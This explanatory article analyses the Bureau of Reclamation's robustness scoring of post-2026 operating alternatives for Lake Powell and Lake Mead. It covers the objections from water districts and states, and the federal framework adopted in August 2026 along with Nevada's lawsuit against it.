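A standard specifies what to measure, the threshold it has to stay above or below, and how often. The lake-level standards are based on the dams' design. Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power when Powell is below 3,490 feet, and releasing water when the lake is that low may damage the dam's outlets. Below 3,370 feet, no water can pass. At Mead, the corresponding levels are 950 and 895 feet. Reclamation required Powell to stay above 3,500 feet and Mead above 975 feet in every month. It allowed a larger margin at Mead because it has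 to deliver water orders it has already approved. Two looser standards required Powell to stay above 3,525 feet and Mead above 1,000 feet in at least 90 per cent of months.

Reclamation also set standards for water deliveries, fish, power and other concerns, and ran more than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects. An alternative's robustness score is the percentage of futures in which it meets the standard.

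### The scores

No Action would return to the practices in place before 2007. Basic Coordination includes only what the government could do without new agreements. Supply Driven sets Powell's yearly release mainly at 65 per cent of the average natural flow over the previous three years. It has two versions, one that gives more weight to legal priority in sharing the cuts and one that relies more on proportional sharing. Enhanced Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility respond to the combined storage of several reservoirs and to recent flows, and make larger cuts.

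The table gives the largest yearly cut in Lower Basin deliveries, including assumed cuts to Mexico, and the scores from *Hydrologic Resources*:

| Alternative | Largest cut (maf) | Powell above 3,500 ft, every month | Powell above 3,525 ft, 90% of months | Mead above 975 ft, every month | Mead above 1,000 ft, 90% of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 20% | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 25% | 40% | 58% | 59% |
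| Supply Driven, priority | 2.1 | 24% | 31% | 71% | 74% |
| Supply Driven, proportional | 2.1 | 24% | 31% | 80% | 81% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 82% | 85% | 75% | 78% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% | 78% | 79% | 80% |

The alternatives with the largest possible cuts keep the lakes highest overall. Delivering less water can always raise a score based only on lake levels, because that score does not count the harm to farms and cities that receive less. The comparison therefore has to include the delivery standards too.

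Reclamation built a public website where people could design their own rules and test them with the same simulation model. The site strongly influenced the design of Maximum Operational Flexibility and helped Reclamation and other agencies set the goals behind Enhanced Coordination. Both sets of rules may therefore have an advantage when Reclamation scores them in that model, although this is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 50 points at Powell.

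### How the standard changes the ranking

Maximum Operational Flexibility ranks first at keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, and Enhanced Coordination ranks first at keeping it above 3,525 feet. The two standards also differ in how often the lake must meet them, but the difference in level alone reverses the order. When Reclamation required Powell to stay above 3,525 feet in every month, Enhanced Coordination still ranked first, with a score between 51 and 60 per cent.

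The likely reason is a rule in Maximum Operational Flexibility. Once Powell falls to 3,510 feet, the dam releases only as much water as flows in, which tends to stop the decline between the two thresholds. The simulated levels fit this explanation. These are Powell's levels at the end of the water year after three years averaging less than 10 maf:

| Share of results below this level | Enhanced Coordination | Maximum Operational Flexibility |
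|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,565 ft | 3,549 ft |
| 25% | 3,528 ft | 3,522 ft |
| 10% | 3,497 ft | 3,508 ft |

Enhanced Coordination usually keeps the lake higher, but in its worst results the lake is lower. The curves cross, like the robustness curves of options A and B in info-gap analysis, so the preferred alternative depends on which lake level matters.

The choice of lake matters even more. The proportional version of Supply Driven has the highest scores at Mead and some of the lowest at Powell. A high score at one lake can mean that the rule has moved water there from the other.

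Some thresholds have a stronger physical basis than others. The 3,500-foot standard is set 10 feet above a level where losses do rise abruptly. Reclamation describes 1,000 feet at Mead as historically important and as providing continuity with earlier analyses. A more damaging level may be 1,035 feet, below which 12 of Hoover Dam's 17 turbines can't run, but none of the four standards uses it.

Losses also begin well above the thresholds, and the pass-or-fail scores don't count them. ENR, an engineering magazine, citing the draft's power analysis, reports that Glen Canyon Dam's power output drops substantially while Lake Powell is still hundreds of feet above the minimum level for generation.

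### Conditions that cause failure

Reclamation also looked for the flows that make each alternative fail. For every future, it calculated 15 statistics, such as the average flow in the driest decade or the flow in the wettest year. For each statistic, an algorithm then chose a threshold separating predicted successes from predicted failures, so that about 90 per cent of the predicted successes were correct. Reclamation reported the statistic that best predicted the failures.

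For Powell's 3,500-foot standard, the best predictor was the driest ten-year average. For Mead's 975-foot standard, it was the driest 20-year average. Each alternative is likely to fail if the flow drops below these values, in maf a year:

| Alternative | Powell: driest 10 years | Mead: driest 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| Supply Driven, priority | 11.9 | 10.9 |
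| Supply Driven, proportional | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 8.0 | 10.1 |

The driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf. A repeat would probably push Powell below 3,500 feet under No Action or Supply Driven. People can use this result without agreeing on how likely such a decade is, whereas a robustness score depends on how many dry sequences the analyst included.

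The selection of futures affects the alternatives' scores much more than their ranking. If Reclamation had left out every future with a decade drier than 8.9 maf, roughly the 18 per cent in which Enhanced Coordination fails the 3,500-foot standard, the two leading alternatives would both score close to 100 per cent. Basic Coordination's score would rise only from 25 to about 30 per cent. If no future had a decade below 12 maf, nearly every alternative would pass.

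The driest decade doesn't fully determine the result, so when two alternatives are close, the one with the lower failure point can still rank below the other under some choices of futures. At Powell's 3,525-foot standard, for example, a continuation of current practices had a slightly lower failure point than Basic Coordination but scored 37 per cent to Basic Coordination's 40.

Reclamation presents the scores as a way to rank alternatives, not as chances of success, and warns that such percentages depend heavily on the flows used.

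All the futures still use the same simulation model and differ only in their flows and starting storage. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) rescored the alternatives under different assumptions about future water demand in the Upper Basin.

### Objections to the analysis

Reclamation received 18,127 submissions on the draft, most of them form letters. In Audubon's *Joint Comment Letter on the Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), conservation groups welcomed the use of many futures. The method had also favoured Maximum Operational Flexibility, an alternative developed from a proposal by a consortium of such groups.

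Sentinel Colorado reports that officials of the Colorado River District, which represents water users in western Colorado, considered the projected flows too optimistic. Their criticism is reasonable for average flows, since nearly three quarters of the sequences are wetter than 2000 to 2024. But at least half of the sequences also contain a 20-year drought worse than any since 1906. A reader who expects an even drier river can use the failure points instead of the scores.

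The Colorado River District's *Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026) also objects that the draft relies on water savings without examining how they would affect the places that give up the water. Several alternatives assume that Upper Basin users will voluntarily save up to 500,000 acre-feet a year, and the simulations count this water as available to support the reservoirs. Reclamation kept its position in the final statement, replying that nobody yet knows which measures users would take and that it would assess any federal decisions about them separately. This reply addresses the scope of the study, but the scores still depend on voluntary savings.

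The climate scientist Brad Udall argued that Supply Driven would perform much like the two leading alternatives if its largest cut were 3 or 4 maf instead of 2.1, according to Sentinel Colorado. The scores only partly support this. Supply Driven already does about as well as those alternatives at Mead, but it does worse at Powell. Because Powell's release depends mainly on past flows, larger cuts downstream would leave more water in Mead but do little for Powell, so the release rule would have to change as well.

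The Imperial Irrigation District, a large agricultural user in California, said that Enhanced Coordination and the proportional version of Supply Driven were unlawful because they spread cuts without following the legal order of priority. Robustness scores can't settle that dispute, and the rule that scores best at Mead may be one the government has no power to impose.

According to Reclamation's summary, the 30 tribes in the basin consider the current management of the river inadequate to protect their needs and rights. Some of their water rights have still not been quantified, so the simulations have to rely on assumptions about how much water tribes will use.

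### The decision in August 2026

The draft named no preferred alternative because the states had not agreed on one, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026). John Berggren of Western Resource Advocates, who helped design parts of the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative, told Aspen Journalism that the aim was a range of alternatives wide enough to cover whatever the government eventually decided (*Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*).

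The states still had no agreement when the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) published the final version of *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* on 31 July. Reclamation proposed a ten-year framework with new operating rules about every two years, instead of adopting the highest-scoring alternative. Powell may release between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year, and cuts to the Lower Basin may reach 3 million acre-feet. Upper Basin savings remain voluntary, at up to 200,000 acre-feet. Reclamation will consult on further action if forecasts put Powell below 3,500 feet or Mead below 1,000 feet.

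The Interior Department adopted the framework on 21 August, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, and issued the rules for 2027 and 2028 the same day. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) describes the details. Releases from Powell are to keep the lake at or above 3,510 feet. The Lower Basin must reduce its use by 1.25 maf a year:

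| State | Permitted use (maf a year) | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.04 | 27.1% |
| California | 3.96 | 10% |
| Nevada | 0.25 | 16.7% |

The three states must also save and store at least 700,000 acre-feet. A federal pool of water will offset up to a quarter of the cuts to Lower Basin tribes. These amounts match what the Lower Basin states proposed on 1 May and what Arizona's water department had asked the government to adopt (ADWR, 2026).

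Revising the rules every two years limits the damage from an outdated model, but new rules can't restore water that users have already taken from the reservoirs. Users also lose some of the predictability that long-term rules are supposed to provide, since a city or irrigation district can't know what the cuts will be after 2028.

The framework has not ended the dispute. The Upper Basin governors said it was not a final solution and that talks would continue. KTNV's *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal* reports that Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, called the reductions in the final statement unrealistic. On 24 August, Nevada and two of its water agencies sued, asking a federal court to block the new rules and set aside the environmental study behind them. They argue that the Interior Department misapplied the law of the river and considered too narrow a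 range of alternatives.
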